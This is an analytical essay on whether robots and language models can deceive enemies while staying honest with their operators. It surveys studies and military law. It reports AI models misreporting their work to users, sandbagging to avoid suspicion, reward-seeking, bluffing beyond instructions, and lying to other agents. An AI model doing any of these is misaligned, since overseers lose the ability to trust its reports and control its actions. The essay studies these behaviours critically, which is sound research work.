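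Sixty people aged 18 to 25 at Penn State each watched 20 rounds, half with the adaptive robot and half with one that chose among the same approaches at random. While the robot moved, they pushed a slider towards the target they expected it to reach. The error score was the slider's average distance from the correct end, from 0 (always right) to 1 (always wrong). The two groups did about equally well for four rounds. After that, people watching the random robot improved, while those watching the adaptive robot did not. The adaptive group's average error was 0.57 in the first round and 0.50 in the twentieth.

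Someone who left the slider in the middle would score an error of 0.5, so on average the adaptive robot kept people uncertain rather than steadily persuading them of something false. In Bell and Whaley's terms, it was better at hiding the true than at showing the false. That may be enough for a military, since an enemy who cannot tell which of two bridges a vehicle is heading for has to defend both.

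Afterwards, the people who had watched the adaptive robot rated it on scales from 1 to 7. They gave it 6.8 for intelligence and 6.1 for entertainment, but only 2.2 for trust. Low trust was the right response to an opponent in a guessing game, but it would be a problem if they later had to work with the robot, because they had come to doubt even its straight routes. A friendly unit that has watched a vehicle mislead the enemy for weeks may similarly doubt what the vehicle's movements mean, and would need another way to check.

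### Arkin's position

Arkin worries that robotic deception will spread beyond the military, but he defends its use in war. In *Robots that Need to Mislead*, he quotes Sun Tzu that all warfare is based on deception, cites the US Army's field manual on deception, and concludes that deception appears to have a valuable role in robotic warfare. He describes the field as still "in its infancy", especially for deceptions that have to last longer than a single encounter.

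In *Ethics of Robotic Deception* (Technology and Society, 2018), Arkin wrote that there were "absolutely no guidelines" for researchers working on robot deception, but he did not argue for a general ban. Kant held that lying is always wrong, but someone who judges actions by their consequences might accept a robot that calms a panicking disaster victim or helps to manage a patient with dementia. Arkin left open whether such cases justify giving a robot the ability to deceive, and suggested that the robotics community or outside bodies might need to set rules.

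In the abstract of *Misdirection in Robot Teams*, Arkin says that an initiative of the engineering association IEEE produced preliminary recommendations on deception by machines, and that he co-chaired the committee responsible. He also describes new research on teams of robots that mislead together. A few robots might imitate a large force, or one might act as a shill, posing as a bystander to make a trick more convincing. If the shill posed as a civilian or a medic to help the others kill, the deception could be perfidious even though no single robot carried out all of it.

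The same Office of Naval Research grant supported the hide-and-seek work and the squirrel study, and Arkin also acknowledged it in his 2018 article. The National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, funded the project on teams. The naval grant confirms the Navy's interest but does not show that the Navy adopted any of these methods. Georgia Tech said in its 2010 announcement that the content does not necessarily represent the official view of the Office of Naval Research.

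Arkin's concern about uses outside the military applies partly to his own proposals. He and Wagner had already suggested in 2011 that search-and-rescue and healthcare robots might deceive the people in their care. Military deception is easier to defend because its target is the enemy and not the robot's operator, whereas these robots would deceive the people they serve.

### When a robot deceives the people it serves

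Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, asked 498 people to judge such cases. Each person read one of three short stories:

- A care robot tells an elderly woman named Maria a lie about her dead husband, to spare her feelings.
- A housekeeping robot in a rented home records the guests without telling them.
- A robot working in a shop expresses pain while it helps to move something heavy, though it cannot feel any.

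Readers rated their approval of the behaviour from −100 to +100 and its deceptiveness from 0 to 100. They also said whether anyone besides the robot had acted deceptively.

| Story | Average approval | Average deceptiveness | Readers who said nobody else was deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie to Maria | +22.7 | 62.4 | 79% |
| Hidden recording | −74.6 | 78.3 | 20% |
| False pain | −39.3 | 60.4 | 75% |

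Readers found the lie and the false pain about equally deceptive but approved only of the lie, which many defended as a way to prevent harm. The hidden recording was the least popular by far, and 58 readers said nothing could justify it. Most readers also considered the people behind the robot, and 111 of them named the owner or manager of the property. Lawyers similarly look for perfidious intent in the people who deploy a machine.

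The study cannot show that people always object most to hidden abilities, because it had only one story of each kind. The hidden-ability story involved secretly filming guests, which invades their privacy as well as deceiving them. A robot with a hidden sensor that called for help when someone fell might have scored much better. In AIhub's *Will humans accept robots that can lie* (2024), Rosero said that written stories give only baseline findings, and that experiments with real or simulated robots would probably reveal more about how people see these deceptions.

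If the finding holds more widely, it matters for operators because a hidden ability, like a misleading report, gives them no reason to ask questions. An operator who later discovers the ability may well wonder what else the machine conceals.

### Trust after a failure or a lie

Trust is hard to restore once a robot has damaged it. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) describes Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert's review of 22 experiments at the University of Michigan, which found that robots cannot rely on apologies to win back trust. *When Robots Say No* (2025) reports an earlier experiment by the same pair, in which apologies, denials, promises and explanations all failed to return trust to its original level, though the robot's repeated failures may not have left enough time for trust to recover.

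The kind of failure also affects how people lose trust in a robot. *Would You Trust Me Now*, a laboratory study by Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf, compared failures of competence with failures of integrity. Failures of integrity did more damage to people's moral trust in the robot, while failures of competence affected trust in its performance. If operators react in the same way, better software might restore their confidence in a drone that misses its target, but they would need some independent check on the reports of a drone that lies about where it flew.

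A robot can also keep someone's trust by being dishonest. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) estimated how people's trust changes when a delivery robot fails. Of every 100 people who trusted the robot highly, about 88 would still do so if it denied responsibility, compared with 74 if it gave a long explanation. The long explanation was better at regaining lost trust, but it won back only about 10 in 100 people. The study advises against denial when the robot is at fault. Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf also found that denial made people more uncomfortable than an apology or compensation did.

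These results suggest that trust is an unreliable measure of honesty. If designers rewarded a military system for keeping its operator's trust high, it might learn to blame its failures on the weather or the enemy. A better measure would compare the system's reports with what happened, even if accurate reports sometimes lowered the operator's trust. A drop in trust after a failure can be useful because it can lead the operator to check the system more carefully.

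The timing of an explanation may also matter. *When Robots Say No* cites research on simulated emergencies in which fewer people followed a robot out of a building when it tried to repair their trust after a mistake than when it did so during the mistake. In the paper's own experiment, the explanation therefore comes during the violation. This supports telling an operator about a false signal before or while the machine sends it, when she can still stop it.

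Students and people recruited online may not react as soldiers would. An operator has training, orders and often other sources of information, and she may accept that her machine deceives the enemy but not expect it to deceive her. She may also have less time to question a report, and more to lose if it is false. Rogers (2024), in *What Happens When a Robot Lies to You*, studied robots that lie for someone else's benefit and how people deal with deceptive machines over time. Even a well-meant lie would be dangerous in a military system. If a drone hid a casualty report to keep its operator calm, she would be making decisions on false information.

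### Testing deception and honesty together

None of these experiments measured whether a robot reported truthfully to its operator while deceiving an enemy. Wagner and Arkin's hiding robot had no operator to report to, and the trust studies didn't include an enemy. A fairly simple experiment could combine the two lines of research.

A third participant could join the hide-and-seek game as the hider's operator. She would see none of the markers and would receive only the robot's report of where it had hidden, what false signal it had left and what it predicted the seeker would do. The experimenters would score the seeker's and the operator's mistakes separately, and would count the robot as failing if it fooled both, no matter how often it escaped.

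If the hider in the original experiment had reported the signal it meant to leave, its report would have been wrong in seven of the 20 games, without any attempt to mislead. The robot would therefore need to look back at the markers and report what it saw, including its mistakes. In the three games where it gave away its own position, an operator with that information could have moved it before the seeker arrived.

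The hardest games would be those in which the robot loses points for reporting honestly. The experimenters could let the operator cancel any trick she thought unlawful, and make a protected sign the most effective false signal available. A robot rewarded only for escaping would then do better if the operator never learned which sign it had used.

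## Experiments with language models that deceive

Researchers can run this kind of three-way test with a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, instead of robots. The model can send an opponent a false message and then write its operator a report about it. Language models readily deceive opponents. It is less clear whether this leads them to deceive the people they work for, and whether developers can train them to report honestly while still deceiving opponents.

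### Deceiving opponents

CICERO, which Meta presented in 2022, played Diplomacy, a board game in which players make and break alliances as they try to conquer the map. Its makers stressed their efforts to keep it honest. The survey *AI Deception* nonetheless found that it planned betrayals, broke agreements and told outright lies. Playing as France, it conspired with Germany to trick England. Once England believed CICERO was protecting the North Sea, CICERO told Germany that the two of them were ready to attack. According to the survey, repeated deception helped it finish first with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up.

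In the North Sea episode, CICERO fooled one player and kept another, Germany, informed, which is what a commander would want from a machine. But Germany was also a rival. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) points out that each player ultimately wants to win alone, so alliances fall apart. The paper looks for deception by comparing a player's messages with the orders the player first intended and those the player finally gave. This comparison can distinguish a promise that was never sincere from one the player meant but later dropped.

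Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, put three newer models in charge of rival nuclear powers: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They played 21 games with a total of 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the crisis, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action from a ladder of 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The signal and the action did not have to match. The model chose both in the same step, so a mismatch was not a later change of mind.

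The models' actions matched their signals about 70 per cent of the time overall, but Gemini's did so only half the time. Claude matched its signals in 84 per cent of low-stakes moves, which built trust. Once a crisis turned nuclear, 70 per cent of Claude's mid-level actions and 60 per cent of its high-level ones were more aggressive than it had announced.

Some of the mismatches may not be lies, because the simulation occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more violent one to imitate an accident. This happened in Payne's most dramatic example. GPT-5.2 had built a reputation for threatening more than it did, and on turn 18 it again signalled an escalation and did little. On turn 19 it announced a nuclear campaign and chose one, but the simulation turned it into all-out war. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack. Payne thinks GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation, but its last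 announcement was true. Any deception was in the earlier bluffs, and GPT-5.2 may not have planned their effect.

In a real war, a false announcement of restraint would count as misinformation, which is a ruse, unless it took a form that the law obliges an enemy to respect, such as a truce. The games could not test whether a model would be honest with a superior, because each model played a national leader who had none.

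In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) gave their models less reason to deceive. Four agents had to spread themselves over four rooms, three with food and one deadly. An agent alone with food scored two points, two agents sharing a food room scored one each, a larger group scored nothing, and an agent in the deadly room lost a point. One agent learned privately which room was deadly. It could earn the top score by warning the others and agreeing who went where, so it had no need to mislead anyone. Eight models each took the informed role 49 times, and the informed agent deceived the others in 73 per cent of the 392 games.

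The deception rate ranged from 6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100 per cent for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. Casey and colleagues count staying silent as deception, and Grok mostly withheld what it knew, whereas the two Claude models proposed the deadly room to another player in more than four-fifths of their games. When the experimenters told all the agents that one of them knew the answer, deception fell sharply in six of the eight models, presumably because silence had become suspicious.

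### Whether the habit spreads

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models (gave finished models further training) on examples in which a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code with a security hole and no warning. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the models then praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts in conversations unrelated to programming. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) puts the rate of misconduct on unrelated tasks at about 20 per cent, up from zero.

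Betley and colleagues also ran a control in which the user requested the same insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. The models did not go on to misbehave more broadly. Betley and colleagues suggested that this was because the training examples no longer implied malice on the assistant's part.

That control is encouraging for anyone who wants a machine to use ruses. The assistant did what the user asked in the control but betrayed her in the harmful version. A ruse that a commander orders is closer to the control, since the machine deceives an enemy on behalf of its own side. This comparison is an inference, because neither version involved deceiving an opponent.

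Dubiński and colleagues later found a weakness in the control. They trained GPT-4.1 on the same classroom examples and, like the original researchers, saw almost no misconduct on ordinary questions. But when they placed those questions inside text that resembled the training requests, mentioning class materials and legitimate purposes, 7.1 per cent of the answers were misaligned, the researchers' term for harmful or hostile. GPT-4.1 trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same added text. GPT-4o, an older model, showed the effect in only 0.3 per cent of answers, so the effect varies a good deal between models.

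They found the same pattern after diluting bad examples with good ones. In one experiment the training data consisted of recipes, and only the fish dishes contained poison. When poisoned fish recipes made up a fifth of the data, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. The model had learned roughly which context called for the bad behaviour, but it also misbehaved in response to a fishing prompt that had nothing to do with recipes.

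A designer might similarly train a model to lie only in messages to the enemy. The operator's questions about an operation would contain many of the same place names, unit names and technical terms as those messages. If the boundary is as loose as it was in the fish experiment, the model might be especially likely to lie when answering these questions, which is when the operator most needs the truth.

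### Permission to deceive

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported on models that learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, for example by tricking the tests that scored their code. Learning to cheat made the models more likely to misbehave in other settings too. Telling the model during training that cheating was allowed substantially reduced this effect. Researchers call this technique *inoculation prompting*, because a prompt that gives the bad behaviour an acceptable explanation seems to protect how the model behaves elsewhere. Anthropic has used it in training its products.

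Permission to use ruses might work the same way. A designer could tell the model throughout its training that it may mislead the enemy within the law but must never mislead its operator. The model would then have an innocent explanation for its lies, as in the classroom control. This too is an inference, because the studies gave models permission to cheat on tests, write bad code or answer trivia wrongly, and none involved military deception.

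A developer who inoculates a model against cheating removes the permission to cheat when training ends, but a military would keep the permission for ruses in the model's instructions in the field, because it wants the ruses to continue. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, under an instruction to do so and to handle "every other input truthfully and helpfully". When they asked it unrelated questions with that instruction still in place, 11.6 per cent of its answers were misaligned. The rate rose to 21.6 per cent when the wrong answers in the training data came from another company's model.

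Changing the instruction does not always solve the problem. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that permission mentioning "malice" prevented nearly all of the spread, while permission mentioning only being "evil" prevented less. It also found that later prompts could bring the suppressed behaviour back fairly easily. Even "You write secure code" did so in models trained on insecure code. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the prompts that revived the behaviour tended to put the model into an internal state close to its state during training, which may partly explain the effect. That result is a correlation in two behaviours of one model family, so it does not establish the cause.

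A more promising variant restricts when the behaviour can appear. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reports that adding a small set of clean examples, in which the model behaves well without any special permission, reduced leakage. The model could still behave badly on request, but the researchers could tie most of the bad behaviour to a password. An army might adapt this so that a model produced false messages only after a commander entered a code. The code would not determine which deceptions the model treated as permissible, so a model with general permission to disguise a network could still imitate the Red Cross.

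### Training a model to confess

In December 2025 OpenAI described a more direct approach, summarised in *Split Personality Training* (2026), in which the model completes its task and then writes a separate confession about how it behaved. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and the confession does not affect the reward for the task, so a model that has cheated loses no reward by admitting it. The method rarely missed misbehaviour.

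The separation would suit a system that uses ruses. Its designers could score messages to the enemy by whether they mislead, and reports to the operator by whether they are true, without letting either score affect the other. However, both kinds of training would change the same model, so one could still interfere with the other. *Split Personality Training* addresses half of this problem by placing an honest persona in an add-on that is switched off while the main model acts, so that training the add-on cannot change how the main model behaves. But the add-on runs on top of the main model, and training the main model to deceive could affect the honest persona.

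Honesty, like misconduct, may spread beyond the examples used to teach it. *Split Personality Training* cites work by Li and others in which models trained to admit factual mistakes in simple quizzes also admitted to hidden objectives when questioned. The gains can be modest. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), fine-tuning for honesty cut deception by agents with an incentive to lie from 51 per cent to 40. In the same study, fine-tuning on dialogues graded for deception had the side effect of raising the share of lies that succeeded from 41 per cent to about 76, whether the training was meant to favour honesty or business results.

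Models can also confess falsely. *Did you lie?* (2026) questioned models about four traits that nobody had trained into them, such as inventing citations. Llama-3.3-70B falsely confessed in 17.5 to 20 per cent of its answers, and two Qwen models did so in no more than 2.5 per cent. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a model with no planted fault invented a specific, sinister-sounding one. In the same paper, the rate of true confessions varied widely with the wording of the question.

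Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a system runs 1,000 missions and sends an unauthorised false signal in 20. It confesses to all 20, but also confesses falsely in 20 per cent of the other 980. The operator receives 216 confessions, of which fewer than one in ten is true. If the rate of false confessions is 2.5 per cent, the operator receives about 45, and nearly half are true. An operator who receives mostly false confessions would soon stop reading them.

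Some methods make a model more honest with everybody, which would defeat the purpose of a ruse. Casey and colleagues tried two of them on Qwen3.6-27B in the game with the deadly room. Shifting the model's internal activity in a direction associated with honesty reduced deception to zero at some settings, and a form of honesty training reduced it to 6 per cent. Both methods made the model more honest with the other players, who in a war would include the enemy. A military would need a model whose honesty depends on the audience, and neither test measured that.

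### Honesty that depends on the grader

Confession training assumes that a model rewarded for honest reports will keep making them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They studied checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model, which are copies saved partway through training, from a run that trained for capability but not safety. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

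| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Further training had made the model much more sensitive to what it thought the grader wanted. The late checkpoint had already been breaking the promise about as often before it read any documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. Its conduct changed because it came to believe that honesty earned the reward. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, followed the grader more strongly after researchers had trained it to cheat on tests, and the gap between its two copies rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

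A truthful report from a reward-seeking model shows only that the model predicts that truthfulness will be rewarded. If a military rewards a system for successful missions in one part of its training and for honest reports in another, the system has to infer which standard applies in the field. If it treats a report to the operator as part of the mission, it may write whatever makes the mission look successful. Højmark and colleagues warn that nothing anchors a reward-seeking model's behaviour when no grader is present. Checking reports at random against independent records would help, provided the system expected the checks to continue after deployment. The o3 results are a worst case in one respect, because companies add safety training before they release a model.

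### How honest models are with their own users

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an earlier test in which a model managed a share portfolio under pressure and received an insider tip. When it later reported to its manager, it sometimes hid its reason for trading.

More recent models still mislead the people they work for. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos, the developer's published account of the model's tests. It describes a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Casey and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Smyth and others in which agents were told to review a set of files. In most runs the agents skipped some files, and in most of those runs they hid this or claimed to have read everything.

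In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured how agents treated both a user and an opponent. Agents bargained with each other over things like the price of a used car. One agent could privately consult its user, played by another language model, who could not see the bargaining and relied on the agent's account of it. The researchers ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models and used a separate model to look for misconduct, such as telling the user that the other side had offered $52 when it had offered $48.

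| Model | Negotiations with misconduct towards its own user | Negotiations with misconduct towards the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.0% | 12.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16.3% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 15.9% | 6.6% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 15.9% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 6.1% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5.1% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.6% | 0.4% |

The models rank in almost the same order in both columns, so those that treated the other side worst generally treated their own users worst too. Most of this pattern may arise because a model that loses track of offers will misinform everyone. Pan and colleagues counted inaccurate statements whether or not the agent meant to deceive, and misconduct brought no better deals. The pattern therefore does not prove that deceit spread from one audience to the other. Some cases are harder to excuse as confusion,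 such as that of an agent that told its user it would make a counteroffer, accepted the other side's terms instead, and blamed "the system".

Agents also bluffed without permission. In one negotiation, the user gave the agent a target price, said it was flexible, and warned against making up a firmer limit, but the agent told the other side that the price was non-negotiable. Agents working with a user turned flexible preferences into fixed demands in about 17 per cent of negotiations, compared with 3 per cent for agents working from written instructions alone. A military would have the same problem if a system added to a ruse that its commander had limited.

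### Lying to colleagues and reporting to the boss

*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) comes closest to testing whether a model can deceive outsiders and stay honest with the person it represents. In its simulated company, personal agents divide up work for four employees. Alice and Carol have each told a friend in confidence that they will not work with Bob, who has harassed them, but one of them has to. Their agents learn this from private messages. When a colleague's agent asks why they want the other job, the agents can lie, reveal the secret, refuse to answer or give in.

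Among agents from seven open-weight models (models that anyone can download), 135 tried to avoid Bob, and 107 of them used deception, though nobody had told them to. Forty-one made false claims, for example that Alice was well prepared for a job she had privately said she would fail at. The other 66 misdirected their colleagues by presenting a true consideration as the real reason.

At the end, each employee asked their agent how it had gone. Taraz and colleagues read the records of 38 agents that had leaked the secret. Most admitted the leak, but about five understated it. One told Carol "private reason protected" minutes after describing its wording, in its reasoning, as "arguably revealing dislike". Bob's agent concluded in 19 runs that a colleague was avoiding him. It told him so plainly in 16 of them and hedged in the other three.

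These reports are fairly candid, but they concern leaks and bad news. Taraz and colleagues did not count how often agents admitted their lies. They mention one agent that noticed its claim was false just after posting it, left it up because it was useful, and admitted this only to Alice. A military would want roughly this behaviour from a system after a lawful ruse, though Alice had not authorised the lie.

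In their written reasoning, 20 of the 41 agents that made false claims first recognised that the claim was false. Eighteen of those then dismissed their doubts, and 12 ended up treating the claim as true. An agent that has convinced itself of a false claim could repeat it sincerely to its operator, so a confession might not reveal the falsehood. To keep an honest log, the agent would have to record the evidence against a message as well as its final view of whether the message was true.

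Many agents also treated misleading but true statements as honest, which is the wrong standard for an operator's purposes. In a second experiment, Alice's agent could accept a movable appointment and then cite it as a reason not to meet Bob. Taraz and colleagues examined the reasoning of 14 agents that did this. Thirteen rejected inventing a reason but considered a true and misleading one honest. A drone that followed the same rule could report two accurate positions on its approved route and leave out the village it flew over in between. Adding the instruction "Never lie" on the employee's behalf hardly helped, as 28 of 100 agents made false claims with it and 30 without it.

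Other benchmarks measure loyalty. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) tests whether an agent leaks its client's secrets or gives in under pressure, but an agent could keep those secrets and still lie to the client. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) concludes that reaching an agreement does not show that an agent represented its user faithfully. In hidden-role games, some players conceal which side they are on, but these deceivers usually have no superior to report to. Researchers do not appear to have tested how a model ordered to deceive an opponent reports that deception to the person who gave the order.

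### From office software to weapons

These findings apply to some military machines more than others. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that misconduct spreads because a language model learns a character from its training examples and then acts in keeping with it elsewhere. A classifier that sorts vehicles into military and medical, or a program that only steers a drone, probably has no such character. The results on insecure code matter more for a language model that briefs the staff and also drafts false radio traffic, plans decoy movements or defends a network.

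Any system that learns from rewards, not just a language model, may learn to mislead its operator if that raises its reward. Mitri and colleagues' robots learned to hide their food without any language, because concealment raised their scores. A simple system would not, however, reason about its grader as the o3 checkpoints did.

Skill at deceiving may also fail to transfer, even between uses that share training methods. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) cites a review of 18 papers and argues that deceptive game programs share training methods and objectives with high-stakes uses such as fraud and disinformation. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) trained models on hidden-role games. Beyond a certain point, more training raised their win rate in the games they practised from 81.1 to 85.6 per cent but lowered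 it in unfamiliar games from 54.4 to 44.7 per cent. A model that deceives well in one military simulator might do worse against a real enemy.

Models sometimes recognise a test, which makes good results hard to interpret. In the simulated company, about a quarter of the agents wrote something that treated the situation, the people or the data as artificial, but Taraz and colleagues found that this did not suppress deception. Højmark and colleagues, however, describe models that sided with the user because they guessed that an evaluator wanted them to. A military exercise would give a model many similar clues, so its reports might be more honest during the exercise than in combat.

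The rates found in these experiments should not be applied to military systems. In Pan and colleagues' negotiations, the rate of misconduct towards the user ranged from 1.6 to 50 per cent among models doing the same job. An army that wanted a model to plan ruses would have to test that particular model with the orders it would actually be given, and test it again after every update.

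## Official requirements and proposed designs

Governments ask whether a new weapon is lawful and whether people can control it, but rarely whether it would deceive its own operator. An engineer who wants to build a system that lawfully deceives the enemy but not its operator has to work from requirements that officials wrote mainly for other purposes.

### Weapons reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The review must cover every rule of the Protocol, including Articles 37 to 39, so it covers perfidy even though Article 36 does not mention it. The article sets no procedure and does not require states to publish their results. The United States, which never ratified the Protocol, reviews weapons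 under its own policy.

Weapons reviews work poorly for ordinary deception equipment. Any radio can transmit a false offer of surrender, but no reviewer would reject a radio for that reason, because the wrong is in someone's later decision to send the message. The designers of an autonomous deception system make part of that decision in advance when they choose which signals it can select and what it is rewarded for. A reviewer therefore has to examine the available signals as well as the hardware. Britain accepts that a review may record limits on how its forces use a weapon, so a British reviewer could approve a decoy drone on condition that it cannot transmit a medical code.

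### American and NATO policy

The US directive on autonomy in weapons, DoDD 3000.09, calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force. A false signal is not itself a use of force, even when an attack follows it. A drone could decide by itself to transmit a medical code and leave the firing decision to an officer, who would exercise judgement over the attack without knowing about the perfidy that made it possible. The directive's 2012 edition listed spoofing and decoys among the possible causes of a weapon's failure, so it treated deception as something an enemy does to the weapon.

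The Department of Defense adopted five principles in February 2020, requiring all its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. NATO's governments agreed a similar set in October 2021 and added explainability. None of the principles is about deception, but two of them relate to honesty towards the operator. A *traceable* system lets people link an output to the inputs that produced it, and an *explainable* one also lets them state the reason for the output. A *governable* system lets people detect unintended behaviour and switch it off.

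The American and NATO principles on traceability require an army's own personnel to understand the system. They do not require the army to publish anything, and they do not use "transparency" as a heading. This mostly removes the conflict between traceability and deception, which would arise if an enemy could trace a system's decisions and so predict them.

NATO requires AI to be "appropriately understandable", but it is not entirely clear how much people must understand. For some algorithms, the requirement might demand very little understanding. There are three main arguments for accepting opaque systems in weapons. First, a system that nobody can explain may be more accurate, and in war an error can kill civilians. Second, explanations of how a system works would help an enemy who stole them. Third, people come to trust a system that keeps giving good results, whether or not they understand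 it.

The first two arguments have some force when applied to explaining why a neural network classified a vehicle as a tank, but they do not justify hiding from an operator that her drone posed as an ambulance. Recording which signal the drone sent does not reduce accuracy, and it reveals far less to a thief than a description of the network would. The third argument is the weakest here, because the experiments on robots that deny their failures suggest that a dishonest system can also keep its operator's trust.

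A system that deceives lawfully also has to tell friends, enemies and third parties apart, so that it misleads only the enemy. This is difficult because a false radar echo reaches every radar in range, including those of civilian air traffic controllers.

### The UN talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that 128 of them have ratified. According to the chair in a United Nations transcript, a group of government experts began working in 2024 on a "rolling text", a draft that the chair revised during the talks. The group adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

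Aurel Sari analyses the report's central definition in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The definition covers a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". Sari thinks the looser wording could bring in sensors and software that might feed into an attack, and that states might then have to review them under Article 36. He doubts the negotiators intended this.

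The broader reading would matter for deception. For example, an unarmed decoy could help find targets by tricking enemy radars into switching on and passing their positions to armed drones. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair also explained on the final day that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its main purpose. An armed drone that spends most of its time as a decoy would still be covered if it can select and attack targets by itself.

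The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the full draft of 18 December 2025, does not mention perfidy, ruses or deception. Several of its provisions would help to control a deceptive system all the same:

- States should ensure that people can deactivate the system in time, or that it can disable or destroy itself.
- States should ensure that the system cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including through learning in the field.
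- Operators should have interfaces they can understand.
- States must have internal procedures for investigating and reporting possible violations.

If permitted disguises count as mission parameters, a state that followed the recommendation on those parameters would have to stop a cyber agent from learning on its own to imitate the Red Cross. A separate provision calls for a new review when a modification significantly affects how the system identifies, selects and engages targets, or its expected effects. A software update that taught a drone new disguises might not trigger that review, because the drone's targeting would stay the same.

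The draft's language on honesty also changed. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected in January that negotiators had deleted a call for the effects of these weapons to be "traceable and explainable" to those responsible for using them. Traceability and explainability were back in the draft by the summer, and the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep them in paragraph 39(c), along with testing in realistic and variable conditions. This is the closest the drafts came to requiring that the operator be given a true account. However, it concerns how the weapon operates, and a government could argue that it does not cover a false radio signal.

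Turkey's statement on the final day shows how much discretion states kept. Turkey agreed to join the consensus on the understanding that the legal reviews in paragraph 37 reflect only each state's existing obligations. It has not joined Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 does not bind it. It also understood the text to allow autonomous functions within parameters a person had authorised beforehand, "including for self-protection and navigation". Much military deception is self-protection, so on Turkey's reading a commander could authorise a drone to protect itself and let it choose the ruse.

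ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that a review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without a treaty, but with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed starting negotiations on a set of rules. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language, which any one country can do because the convention works by consensus. For at least two more years, the limits on deceptive machines will come mainly from existing law, national policy and the constraints engineers build into them.

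### Arkin's ethical governor

In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner describe a way to build legal limits into a machine. Their *ethical governor* is a program that sits between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out. They named it after the device that kept steam engines within safe speeds. They built a prototype in a robot simulator, and the US Army Research Office funded the work.

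The governor stores each rule as a record of its type, legal origin, description, logical condition, and whether it is active. One prohibition protects cultural property. Its condition is true if the robot has identified a target and that target is close to a cultural landmark.

The governor considers an attack only if a person has authorised lethal force, there is a military need for it, and someone has accepted responsibility. It then proceeds as follows:

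1. It turns sensor readings and mission data into simple statements, such as "the target is near a medical facility", and updates them every time the robot proposes an action.
2. It checks that the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. If not, the robot holds its fire and can move to get a better view.
3. It tests every active prohibition. If the condition of even one is true, it blocks the attack.
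4. It looks for an obligation in the rules of engagement that requires force. Without one, the robot does not fire.
5. It searches the available weapons, firing patterns and release positions for a combination likely to stop the target with the least harm to civilians. If no combination is proportionate, the robot does not fire.
6. It releases the attack to the hardware only if all these checks succeed.

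When the governor blocks an attack, it notifies the planning software so that the robot can find another course of action. It also informs the operator which rule was involved. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the governor sends friendly forces a request to take him prisoner.

The design has two features that a system needs to deceive lawfully. Its prohibitions are absolute, so no military gain can outweigh them. The check is also separate from the planner, so a planner trained by reward does not determine whether the rules apply. But the check is reliable only if the statements in the first step are correct. Arkin and colleagues assume that robots will one day identify targets accurately, and acknowledge that this was beyond the technology of the time in most situations.

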